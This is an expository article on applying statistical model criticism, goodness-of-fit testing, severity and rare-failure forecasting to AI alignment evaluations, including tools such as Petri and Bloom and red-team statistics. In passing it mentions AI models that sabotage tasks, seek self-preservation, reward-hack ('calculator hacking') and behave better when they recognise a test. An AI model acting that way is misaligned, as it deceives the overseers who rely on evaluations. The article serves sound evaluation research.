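# Statistical model criticism and the evaluation of AI alignment

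## What is model criticism, and what does an AI evaluation give it to criticise?

Model criticism is the branch of statistics that studies how a statistical model fails to match its data and uses those failures to improve the model. A statistical model is a set of assumptions that assigns a probability to every result a study might produce. The assumptions are always simplifications, so much of the work is finding where they lead to wrong conclusions. The statistician George Box developed much of the theory in papers from the 1970s and 1980s, and the computer scientist David Blei later adapted it for machine learning.

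Alignment evaluation, a younger practice than statistical model criticism, tests whether an AI model (a trained system such as a large language model) behaves as its developers and users intend, which is separate from how capable it is. Evaluators typically put the AI model in a set of situations, count how often it misbehaves and report a rate. Every such rate rests on assumptions about probability, and statistical model criticism applies to those assumptions. It is harder to say whether it applies to the AI model's conduct, because deceiving a user is a different fault from fitting a set of data badly.

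### A count of failures

Suppose an evaluator gives an AI model ten tasks and records y, the number of runs in which it reports work it has not done. The evaluator wants to know θ (theta), the share of runs in which this would happen in the long run. θ is a parameter, meaning a quantity that belongs to the statistical model and that nobody observes directly.

Two assumptions connect the count with the parameter. Each run fails with the same probability θ, and the outcome of one run has no bearing on the others. The probability of y failures in ten runs is then

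p(y | θ) = C(10, y) θ^y (1 − θ)^(10 − y),

where the upright bar means "given" and C(10, y) is the number of ways to choose which y runs fail. If θ is 0.2, exactly three failures have a probability of 0.20. If θ is 0.3 the figure is 0.27, and if θ is 0.5 it is 0.12. Holding y at the observed three and letting θ vary in this way gives the likelihood, the probability of the observed data as a function of the unknown parameter. It peaks at 0.3, the observed share, but with only ten runs it falls away slowly on either side.

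The evaluator may also know something about θ before seeing the new data, perhaps from testing similar AI models. A prior is a probability distribution over θ that expresses this knowledge. The example here borrows its numbers from Box (1982), *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, which uses ten trials and a prior centred on 0.2. That prior carries about as much weight as twenty earlier runs with four failures. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that the probabilities add up to one. The result is the posterior, the distribution of θ given the data. After three failures in ten runs, its mean is 0.23, between the prior's 0.2 and the observed 0.3.

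Nothing so far has tested the assumptions. To test them, the evaluator needs a test statistic, which is any number computed from the data, and a reference distribution, which describes how often that number would take each possible value if the statistical model were right. The count y can itself be the test statistic. Suppose the evaluator assumes that θ is exactly 0.2. If eight of ten runs fail, the p-value is the probability of eight or more failures under that assumption, about 0.00008. In general, a p-value is the probability, computed as if the statistical model were right, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For three failures it is 0.32, so that result would not be surprising. People often misread a p-value as the probability that the statistical model is true, but it can't be, because the calculation assumes that the model is true.

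### Estimation and criticism

Bayes' theorem and the p-value are used to answer different questions, and statisticians have long argued over which should take priority. Box (1980), in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness*, held that science needs both and alternates between estimation, which uses Bayes' theorem, and criticism, which uses the p-value. In estimation, the investigator assumes the statistical model is right and works out what the data imply about its parameters. In criticism, the investigator doubts the statistical model and considers whether it could plausibly have produced the data. Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, described the same person acting as the statistical model's sponsor and then as its critic.

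Forecasting from a series of measurements over time is an example of this alternation between fitting a model and criticising it. The analyst plots the series, guesses the form of a statistical model for it, and estimates the model's parameters as though the guess were correct. The analyst then examines the residuals, which are the differences between the fitted model's predictions and what happened. If the residuals contain a pattern, the form was wrong, and the pattern is a clue to a better one.

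Box gave the division a mathematical form. He counted the prior as part of the statistical model, so that the whole of it is the joint distribution of data and parameter, p(y, θ) = p(y | θ) p(θ). The rules of probability allow the same joint distribution to be split in another way:

p(y, θ) = p(θ | y) p(y).

Estimation uses the factor p(θ | y), which is the posterior, and criticism uses the factor p(y), which is the predictive distribution. The evaluator can compute p(y) before any runs take place by averaging the probability of each possible count over the values of θ, weighted by the prior. For the ten runs and Box's prior, the predictive distribution is as follows.

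| Failures in ten runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.163 | 0.261 | 0.245 | 0.170 | 0.095 | 0.043 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.00001 |

Box's check adds up the probabilities of every outcome that is no more probable than the observed one. For three failures the sum is 0.49 (Box printed 0.42, apparently by mistake), and neither figure gives reason to doubt the statistical model. For eight failures the sum is 0.0013, so something in that model is probably wrong.

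After eight failures, Bayes' theorem still gives a posterior, with a mean of 0.4. This posterior gives very little probability to the observed share of 0.8 and is far from the prior's centre of 0.2. The arithmetic is correct, but the result is a compromise that neither the prior nor the data supports. The evaluator could not have learned this from calculating the posterior, which is why Box wanted to check p(y) first. If the prior allows only θ = 0.2, the posterior stays at 0.2 whatever the data, and the check on p(y) becomes the ordinary significance test, with a p-value of 0.00008. Box thought this was the most satisfactory justification for the ordinary test.

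A low value shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause. The prior may have been too optimistic, or the runs may not have been independent, for example because several tasks relied on the same broken tool. Bailey and Box therefore distinguished an overall check on the data from checks of a single assumption, which they thought more useful. An experimenter who suspects that the laboratory's temperature affects the measurements can check whether the residuals rise or fall with temperature. Similarly, an evaluator who suspects a broken tool could compare the tasks that use it with those that do not.

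Checks aimed at a particular assumption need detailed data. Bailey and Box tried theirs on a textbook example of ten observations assumed to be normally distributed, and the prior passed. They could not check the assumption of normality, because the textbook gave only the mean and the sum of squares. Outside critics of an AI evaluation are similarly limited in what they can check if it publishes a rate but withholds the individual runs.

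### Why criticism needs samples that never occurred

The check on p(y) compares the observed count with counts that could have occurred but did not. Many Bayesians distrust this kind of reasoning, which statisticians call frequentist or sampling reasoning because it considers how often a result would occur if the study were repeated many times. Box thought it was unavoidable, because judging whether a sample was likely to arise under some assumptions requires comparing it with the other samples that could have arisen.

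Suppose the evaluator had instead planned to continue until the eighth failure, and this took ten runs. The likelihood would have the same shape as before, so the posterior would be the same too. The check would change somewhat, because the imagined repetitions would differ in the number of runs instead of the number of failures. Box accepted this difference. In estimation, the likelihood contains everything the data can reveal about θ, but only because the investigator has agreed for the time being not to question the statistical model.

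The Bayesian alternative is to list several rival sets of assumptions and compute the posterior probability of each. Box objected that the list has to be complete. Suppose three candidates have posterior probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998, but a fourth that nobody thought of is a thousand times more probable, given the data, than the other three together. Including it would have reduced the third candidate's probability from 0.998 to about 0.001. Examining the third candidate's residuals could have exposed the problem, and perhaps hinted at the missing candidate, without anyone having to specify it beforehand.

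Box's argument is hard to rebut where investigators expect to be surprised, as they do with new AI models, but it does not settle which imagined samples the data should be compared with. The distribution p(y) is an awkward choice when the investigator knows little in advance. Bailey and Box found that with a very vague prior, the data cannot formally be checked against the prior, although residuals can still be checked. A later method, the posterior predictive check, avoids much of this difficulty by simulating the comparison data from the posterior. The philosophical dispute also continues. Blei (2014), in *Build, Compute, Critique, Repeat*, recommended model criticism while noting that some theoretical frameworks still consider it incoherent.

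### Box's loop, and what is worth worrying about

Blei's article turned Box's account of science into a working procedure for data analysis and named it "Box's loop". The analyst builds a statistical model from assumptions about hidden structure in the data, infers the hidden quantities (estimation), and then compares the statistical model's predictions with the data (criticism). If the result is good enough, the analyst applies the statistical model to the problem; otherwise, the analyst revises it and repeats the process.

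One of Blei's examples shows why model criticism is needed. A common technique sorts data points into a fixed number of clusters. If an analyst sets the number to four, it will produce four clusters from any data, including data that has none. Successful inference therefore doesn't show that the assumptions were sensible. Blei also distinguished criticism from model selection, which is choosing the best of several candidates. An analyst with only one statistical model can still learn where it fails, and the best of several may be bad.

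If every statistical model is wrong somewhere, a determined critic will always find a fault. In *Science and Statistics* (1976), Box advised scientists to look for what is importantly wrong and not worry about mice when there are tigers about. Blei similarly recommends checking whether a statistical model is good enough "in the ways that matter".

How much a false assumption matters depends on the data as well as on the assumption. The standard method of fitting a curve to experimental results assumes, in effect, that the chance of a bungled run is exactly zero, which no experimenter believes. Box's 1982 paper describes two data sets from experiments of the same design, refitted with a small allowance for bungled runs. In one, which seemed to contain one or two bad values, allowing even a 0.005 chance per run changed the estimates a lot, and larger allowances hardly changed them further.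 In the other, which seemed clean, the allowance made almost no difference.

For the evaluator with ten tasks, slight differences in difficulty between tasks are probably a minor problem. A grader that misses half of the false reports is a much more serious one, because it halves the reported rate no matter how many runs the evaluator adds.

Because Box worried selectively, he was also relaxed about formality. He treated a predictive check as a rough comparison of signal with noise, often best made by eye on a graph, and useful mainly for deciding which oddities to pursue. The check still has to take noise into account, because people can see patterns in almost anything. Box was also wary of trying to settle everything in one large study. As a rule of thumb, he recommended spending no more than a quarter of the budget on the first design, because that is when the investigator knows least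 about the problem.

### How an alignment evaluation produces a rate

An alignment evaluation tests an AI model in scenarios, such as a conversation with a user who wants flattery or an office task in which the model could quietly sabotage the work. A language model's output usually varies between runs, so evaluators run many scenarios, or the same one many times. A judge, usually another AI model, then reads the transcripts and decides which contain the misbehaviour being tested for. The misbehaviour rate is the share of transcripts that contain it.

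Much of this is now automatic. Petri, an open-source tool that the AI company Anthropic created and later gave to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, uses three AI models. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, an auditor reads a short instruction, invents a user and a setting, and converses with the target, the model being tested, for up to 30 turns. The auditor can also roll the conversation back and try a different approach. A judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, including unprompted flattery and awareness of being tested, and cites the messages that support each score. Petri comes with more than 170 instructions for the auditor. Anthropic has used it in assessing every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

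Petri explores many behaviours at once, while a companion tool, Bloom, measures one behaviour closely. Bloom's main result is the "elicitation rate", the share of runs that an AI judge scores at 7 or more out of 10. Anthropic used Bloom to test 16 AI models for four behaviours, including sabotage over long tasks and self-preservation. Each set of tests had 100 runs, and Anthropic repeated it three times, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the judge.

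The share of runs at or above the threshold has the same structure as the count of failures in ten tasks. Here y is the number of such runs and θ is the underlying rate, and attaching a margin of error to the result requires assumptions about how the runs vary.

### Three objects of criticism

The evaluator in the earlier example expected about two failures in ten runs and found eight. The difference might come from how the evaluator turned the count into a rate, from how the AI model behaved, or from the forecast. Each possibility calls for a different comparison and a different repair.

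The measurement model is the statistical model that turns raw results into a score, a rate or a trend. In the example, its assumptions are that every run has the same chance of failing, that the runs are independent, and that the judge makes no mistakes. Bloom's threshold adds another choice, since a cut-off of 6 would generally give a higher rate than a cut-off of 7 from the same transcripts. Box's methods apply here with little change. If the assumptions fail, the evaluator revises the analysis or the grading, not the AI model. NIST, the US standards agency, makes the related demand that an evaluation's tasks and scoring capture what the evaluator intended and hold up against an AI model that finds an unintended way to pass.

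The measurement may, however, be sound, and the AI model may really file false reports in most of its runs. In this case the evaluator compares the AI model's outputs with a reference for good behaviour, such as a written specification, a scoring guide or the conduct of a careful human worker, and the AI model itself needs repair. Box's methods carry over less easily here, because a scoring guide sorts outputs into acceptable and unacceptable without specifying how probable each should be, and so provides no p(y) to use as a reference distribution. Retraining an AI model also changes the source of all later data, whereas revising a statistical model leaves the data as they were.

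A forecast about deployment can be wrong even when the evaluator measured behaviour in the test correctly, if real use differs from the test conditions. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested such forecasts at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. An AI grader with fixed instructions then measured the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and these rates were the forecasts. After release, they applied the same grader to real conversations with the new model.

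When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 84% of cases. GPT-5.4 was the only release for which the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes. Its forecast rates were on average no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, which means earning credit by a trick instead of doing the intended work. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

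Williams and colleagues then looked for the assumption at fault, much as Bailey and Box would have advised. The method assumes that the new AI model will meet the same kinds of conversation as the old one, and that the simulation reproduces the working environment, including the tools the AI model can call. To separate the two, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in conversations from its own deployment. Because these were conversations the model had actually met, any remaining error had to come from the environment. Most of the large errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from there. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The next revision should therefore simulate tools more faithfully.

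This comparison does not test the assumption that the grader is accurate. The forecast and the outcome both relied on the same grader, which Williams and colleagues had validated but acknowledge may be imperfect. If it overlooks some form of deception, it will tend to do so both before and after release, and the forecast and outcome would then agree closely even though both were too low. An accurate forecast is therefore good evidence about what the grader will report in deployment, but only a separate criticism of the measurement model can establish how much misbehaviour the grader misses.

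## What does it show when a goodness-of-fit test is passed?

Goodness-of-fit tests compare observations with the pattern that a statistical model predicts. The data pass if the p-value is above a threshold that the analyst chose beforehand, usually 0.05. How much a pass supports the model depends on which faults the test would have detected. Box's check has the same limitation. When three of the ten runs failed in the earlier example, it gave no reason to doubt the model but little reason to trust it, because ten runs can reveal only a large fault.

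### Two standard tests

The chi-square test, which Karl Pearson published in 1900, works on counts. Suppose an evaluator gives an AI model 100 prompts in each of five languages and counts 2, 3, 4, 4 and 12 failures. The total is 25 failures on 500 prompts, a misbehaviour rate of 5%. That figure is a fair summary if the rate is the same in every language. Each language should then have about 5 failures and 95 successes.

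For each of the ten counts, the test takes the difference between the observed count O and the expected count E, squares it and divides by E. The statistic is the sum of the results:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E.

Dividing by E measures each difference relative to the expected count, so seven extra failures when 5 are expected matter more than seven missing successes when 95 are expected. The failure counts differ from 5 by −3, −2, −1, −1 and 7, and the squares of these differences add up to 64. The success counts differ from 95 by the same amounts in the opposite direction, so their squares also add up to 64. The statistic is therefore 64/5 + 64/95, or about 13.5.

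If the failure rate is the same in every language, the statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution, though the approximation becomes unreliable when the expected counts fall much below 5. The distribution's shape depends on its degrees of freedom, the number of counts that can vary freely. There are five failure counts, but the evaluator used their total to estimate the common rate, which leaves four degrees of freedom. The statistic would then average 4 and reach 13.5 only about 1% of the time, so the assumption of a common rate is probably wrong. The fifth language alone contributes 10.3 of the 13.5, and its observed failure rate is more than twice the overall 5%.

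The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test applies to measurements on a continuous scale. Suppose the evaluator records how far through the conversation each of the 25 failures occurred, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and assumes that every point is equally likely. For each point t, the test compares the share of failures that occurred by t with the predicted share, which here is t. It takes the largest gap, D, and multiplies it by the square root of n, the number of observations. A result above about 1.36 rejects the statistical model at the 0.05 level. If 20 of the 25 failures came in the first half, the gap at the midpoint is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the statistic is at least 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 and the test rejects the model. The threshold of 1.36 holds only if the analyst specified the full predicted distribution before seeing the data. If the analyst estimated part of the distribution from the same data,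 the correct threshold is lower.

### Sample size and power

Suppose the true failure rates in the five languages are 2%, 3%, 4%, 4% and 12%. With 100 prompts per language, the chi-square test has a power of about 85%, which is the probability that it detects the difference. With 50, the power is only about one half. An evaluator who got a pass from the smaller study would have learned little, because the test passes about half the time even when one language fails several times as often as the others. Treating such a result as evidence of no difference is what Mayo and Spanos (2006) call the "fallacy of acceptance".

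Very large samples cause the opposite problem. If the true rates differ, the chi-square statistic exceeds the value expected under a common rate by an amount that grows, on average, in proportion to the number of prompts. Suppose the rates are 4.9% in one language, 5.1% in another and 5% in the other three. With a million prompts per language, the statistic would be around 46 and the p-value a few in a billion. The test would decisively reject a common rate, though few evaluators would care about a difference of 0.2 percentage points. Since no statistical model is exactly right, the test will reject any model if the sample is large enough. Evaluators therefore have to consider the size of the difference along with the p-value to distinguish important errors from unimportant ones, which Box called tigers and mice.

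### Why no test looks everywhere

A test with good power against one kind of fault can have almost none against another. Suppose 12 of the 25 failures fall in the first quarter of the conversation, 12 in the last quarter and one exactly in the middle. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is then about 1.2, and the data pass. If the evaluator divides the conversation into fifths, the counts are 10, 2, 1, 2 and 10, where the statistical model predicts 5 in each. The chi-square statistic is 16.8, with a p-value of about 0.002. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test misses the pattern because it is most sensitive to shifts in the median, and the median here is exactly where the model predicts. The chi-square test would miss any pattern wholly inside one of the fifths.

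Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proved that every test has blind spots of this kind. The proof treats each way in which the true distribution can depart from the statistical model as a direction. Two directions are orthogonal if the best test for one does no better than chance against the other. Let α be the test's false-alarm rate and K the size of the departure, measured relative to what the sample can detect. For each direction, take the power minus α and square it. Janssen showed that the sum of these squares over all orthogonal directions cannot exceed

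α(1 − α)(e^(K²) − 1).

With α = 0.05 and K = 2, the limit is about 2.5. A one-sided test aimed at a single direction would detect a departure of size K in that direction 64% of the time. A test that spread its sensitivity evenly over 1,000 directions would detect a departure of that size in any one of them at most 10% of the time, compared with 5% by chance alone.

With more data, the trade-off remains but applies to smaller departures. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test will eventually detect any fixed departure as the sample grows, but at every sample size some departures are near the limit of detection, and the test detects only a few kinds of these well. Some tests use the data to select which departures to target, but Janssen (2003), in *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected*, found that none of these is best overall either. Janssen advised learning which directions of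 departure a test favours and choosing a test that suits the faults the experiment is likely to have. A report that the data passed a goodness-of-fit test is therefore incomplete unless it names the test and the faults that the test could have detected.

### Severity

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has built a general account of evidence on this concern. According to *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025), data support a hypothesis only if they agree with it and the hypothesis would probably not have passed the test so well if it were false. Mayo calls the second condition severity. Severity differs from power because the analyst calculates it after the test, for the observed result and the particular claim at issue.

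Suppose an AI model produces no failures in n safety tests, and the evaluator wants to claim that its failure rate is below p. The result agrees with the claim, so the strength of the evidence depends on the severity of the test, which here is the probability of at least one failure if the rate were p, or 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 520 tests, this probability is 99.5% for a rate of 1% but only 41% for a rate of 0.1%. The result is therefore strong evidence that the rate is below 1% and poor evidence that it is below 0.1%. It cannot be scored as evidence that the model is "safe" unless the evaluator specifies which failure rate the test should have ruled out.

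Many Bayesians reject severity, as they do Box's check, because it depends on results that did not occur. This disagreement matters when evaluators choose what to report. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1% and a developer runs five suites of 520 prompts. Each suite has a 59% chance of producing no failures, so the chance that at least one is clean is about 99%. If the developer publishes only a clean suite, the Bayesian assessment of that suite is the same as if it had been the only one run, because the probability of its data under each hypothesis is the same. Its severity, however, is close to zero, because the developer would almost certainly have had a clean suite to publish anyway. A Bayesian can correctly reply that the other four suites are also data and should not have been left out, but this helps only readers who know that those suites exist.

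### The rule of three

An evaluator who wants a single number from a clean result can fix the severity at 95% and solve for the rate. The upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have had a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983. No failures in 520 trials gives an upper bound of about 0.57%, or one in 174. At that rate, an AI model that handles a million similar conversations a day would fail in about 5,700 of them. The 95% describes the method, which gives a bound at or above the true rate in at least 95% of repeated studies. It is not the probability that the true rate is below 0.57%, because calculating that would require a prior.

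*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how often an AI model with a given failure rate would produce a clean result by luck.

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
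| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The first column is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and the second is the size of the largest of the eight public test suites Kaur examined. Suites of this size can rule out common failures but not rare ones.

All of these figures, like the calculation for ten runs, assume that the trials are independent and equally likely to fail. Evaluators often write many prompts from one template, and the AI model may handle all of them well or all of them badly. If 520 prompts came from 52 templates and the prompts within each template always had the same outcome, the test would amount to only 52 trials, and the upper bound would be nearly 6%. The bound also applies only to situations like those in the test.

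### When a clean result outweighs a failure

Kaur mainly asked how far a clean result should change an evaluator's mind. The analysis compares two hypotheses about an AI model, an elevated failure rate of 0.1% and an acceptable one of 0.05%. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower, and multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. The probability of no failures in 520 prompts is 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower, so the ratio is 0.77. An evaluator who gave the higher rate a 50% probability before the test would lower it to about 44%. One failure would give a ratio of 1.54 and raise the probability from 50% to about 61%.

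A single failure is therefore the stronger evidence in this case, but not in every case. When one hypothesis puts the failure rate at p and the other at half of p, a single failure and a clean result on n prompts are equally strong evidence at about p = 0.69/n, which is 0.133% for 520 prompts. If p is higher than that, a clean result is the stronger evidence, because a failure rate of p would probably have produced at least one failure.

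Kaur uses this to argue that safety benchmarks are more informative than their critics allow. In Kaur's example, which compares failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure. This is less striking than it sounds, because a 1% rate predicts about five failures in 520 prompts, so a single failure also favours the lower rate. If the higher rate is still twice the lower, one failure counts against the AI model only when the higher rate is below about 0.27%. A clean result outweighs an opposing failure only when the higher rate is between 0.133% and 0.27%.

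The analysis is discouraging for rare failures. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the most that an evaluator could feasibly run. For any failure rate below about 1 in 72,000, seeing no failures in that many prompts would lower the odds of that rate, relative to a rate half as large, by less than a factor of two.

Mayo, like Box, warns that all the hypotheses in such a comparison may be wrong. If 10 of the 520 prompts failed, the likelihood ratio would favour a failure rate of 0.1% over one of 0.05% by nearly 800 to 1. But the observed rate would be 1.9%, so the evaluator would have very strong evidence for a figure that is almost certainly far too low. Evaluators should therefore report a likelihood ratio with an upper bound or an estimate of the rate, neither of which depends on the two rates they chose to compare.

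Evaluators can get more from each trial by using a better test. In red teaming, testers actively try to make an AI model misbehave, and they usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Kaur shows that this is the wrong measure of a test's value. Let q₁ be the probability that a red-team campaign succeeds against an AI model with the elevated risk, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If n independent campaigns all fail, the likelihood ratio is

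[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n.

Suppose that q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1. One failed campaign then gives a ratio of 1/9. A fixed set of prompts with rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts to give the same ratio. If q₀ is 0.85 instead, five failed campaigns together provide less evidence than the single campaign above. If both are 0.9, a failed campaign provides no evidence, even though the attack success rate against risky AI models is still 0.9. These rates are Kaur's hypothetical examples.

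To measure q₁, evaluators need to run the campaign against an AI model that they know has the fault. Kaur found that laboratories often build such AI models but almost never report the result. Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires an AI model known to be acceptable. Evaluators must also count each campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because a skilled tester bases each prompt on the previous answers. The calculation overstates the evidence if the AI model being tested recognises the campaign and behaves better than usual.

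### Extrapolating to failures nobody has seen

AI models may answer billions of queries after release, so evaluators want to forecast failures too rare to appear in any test. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes the simplest method, which is to multiply the observed failure rate by the expected number of queries. This forecast depends heavily on what counts as a failure, and it is zero whenever the test finds no failures.

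*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses near misses instead. A harmful query that an AI model refuses once might still succeed once in 10,000 attempts. This chance is the query's elicitation probability, and much of the risk in deployment comes from the few queries where it is highest. The method takes the ten highest probabilities in the test, converts each probability p to the score −log(−log p), and plots the scores against the logarithm of how rare they are. It then fits a straight line to these points and extends it to rarer queries.

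A straight line on this scale means that each tenfold increase in rarity multiplies −log p by the same fraction. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has one above 0.001. The fraction is then 0.75. Applying it twice more gives a forecast that one query in 100,000 has a probability above about 0.02.

Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this kind of forecast, the figure was 72%, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence as a stand-in for harmful answers in general, and none extrapolated by more than a factor of about 1,000.

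In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) identified two assumptions behind the method. One is that the line stays nearly straight through the tail, the part of the distribution with the highest scores, as far as the rarity that matters in deployment. If the tail is heavier than the line implies, the forecast will tend to be too low.

The other assumption is that the test includes the kinds of query that will lead to the worst behaviour. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes an AI model comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably include no such prompts, while ten billion queries in deployment would include about a hundred. The line fitted to the test results would describe only the ordinary prompts. No forecasting method can correct this if the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts gives no information about its behaviour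 on the rare ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven AI models. In one case they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, although the deployment set was only about eight times as large as the test set.

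Another approach makes rare failures more common and then corrects for this, which avoids guessing the shape of the tail. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used it in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They first showed how much single answers can miss by giving five AI models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most probable answer, but it complied at least once with 74% of them when they sampled 10,000 answers to each.

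Sampling 10,000 answers per request takes a lot of computation, so the researchers altered the AI model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that complies more often. They sampled from this version and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's weights and works well only if the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original.

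These estimates are for one exact wording of a request. When Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword the requests without trying to make them more effective, the estimated probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, one rewording raised the estimate from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The researchers could still predict the worst case among unseen rewordings quite accurately from a sample of 30% of the rewordings. But they split the rewordings at random, so most requests probably had versions in both the sample and the unseen set. The result is good evidence about new wordings of familiar requests, but much weaker evidence about new kinds of request.

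*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating the probability of extreme behaviour from an AI model's answers alone. It starts with randomly generated prompts, keeps those with the most extreme results, generates variations on them and repeats. If each round keeps a tenth of the prompts, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 1,000. The researchers applied the method to excessively long and repetitive answers, using as few as 200 queries per AI model. It makes no assumption about the shape of the tail, but the probabilities apply only to the artificial distribution that generated the prompts, and they changed substantially when the researchers used a different one. Eshra and colleagues therefore offer them as a common measure for comparing AI models, not as estimates of how often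 the behaviour occurs in deployment.

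## How does a posterior predictive check work, and how far can it be trusted?

The chi-square and Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests rely on reference distributions derived in advance, which hold only for fairly simple statistical models. When an analyst fits hundreds of parameters or restricts their values, there is often no formula for how much misfit to expect from chance alone. A posterior predictive check uses simulation instead. The analyst fits the statistical model, uses it to generate many artificial data sets, and checks whether the real data would stand out among them.

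### A brain scan without a reference distribution

Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, gave the method its present form. They began with a medical image for which the older tests did not work. In positron emission tomography, a ring of detectors around the head counts gamma rays from a radioactive tracer, and the analyst uses the counts to reconstruct an image of where the tracer is in the brain. A typical scan has about six million counts, which in this case fell into 22,464 bins. The statistical model assumed that the count in each bin varied independently around the value implied by the image, and that the amount of tracer could not be negative anywhere in the image.

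The researchers measured misfit with the chi-square sum over all the bins. For the true image, this sum would average 22,464 and rarely exceed 23,000. For the best image they could find, it was about 30,000, so the statistical model was clearly wrong somewhere.

The sum would be harder to judge after some repairs to the model. Suppose they brought the sum down to 22,000, or to 20,000. Both figures are below 23,000, but fitting a whole image to the counts lowers the sum by itself. In the earlier example of five languages, estimating one common failure rate used up one degree of freedom. Here the image has more pixels than there are bins, but the pixels can't adjust freely because they can't take negative values. This makes it hard to say how many degrees of freedom the fit uses up, and without that number the analyst can't choose a chi-square distribution for the comparison. Close calls like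 this are common in careful work because analysts repair the obvious failures first.

### The procedure

Let y be the observed data and θ all the unknown parameters. A discrepancy, D(y, θ), is a number that measures one way the data and the statistical model may disagree. It can depend on the data alone or also on the parameters. The check has four steps.

1. Draw a value of θ from its posterior distribution.
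2. Use that θ to simulate a replicated data set, y_rep, with the same design as the real one.
3. Calculate the discrepancy for both data sets, D(y_rep, θ) and D(y, θ).
4. Repeat a few thousand times and count how often the replicated discrepancy is at least as large as the observed one.

The share of such cases estimates the posterior predictive p-value:

p = P[D(y_rep, θ) ≥ D(y, θ) | y].

A value near 0 means that the real data fit the statistical model worse than almost any replication does. A value near 1 can also be a warning, because the real data fit the model more closely than expected by chance.

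Donald Rubin defined such checks in 1984 for statistics that depend only on the data. Gelman and colleagues extended them to discrepancies that also depend on θ. This lets an analyst compare the data with every plausible version of the statistical model, not only the best-fitting one, without refitting the model to each replication. The analyst can use the same simulations for any number of discrepancies.

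The researchers preferred graphs to p-values where a graph was possible. In one example, they modeled deaths among insurance customers aged 35 to 64, assuming that the death rate rises faster and faster with age. The p-value for a chi-square discrepancy was 6.3%, which is hard to interpret by itself. Plotting the replications showed that most of them had more deaths at the oldest ages than the real data did. The insurer had very likely turned away some high-risk older people.

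In a comment published with the article, the statistician David Draper pointed out that the misfit at older ages would make the mortality model unsuitable for some uses but would be unimportant for others, and that a p-value doesn't help to identify which uses are affected.

### Twenty scenarios, ten runs each

Suppose an evaluator runs an AI model ten times in each of 20 scenarios. The model misbehaves every time in four scenarios and never in the other 16. That makes 40 failures in 200 runs, a misbehaviour rate of 20%.

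The simplest measurement model gives all 200 runs the same failure rate. With a flat prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand, the posterior is centred on 20% and lies mostly between 15% and 26%. If the discrepancy is the total number of failures, replicated data sets average 41 failures and the p-value is about 0.54, so the check shows no misfit.

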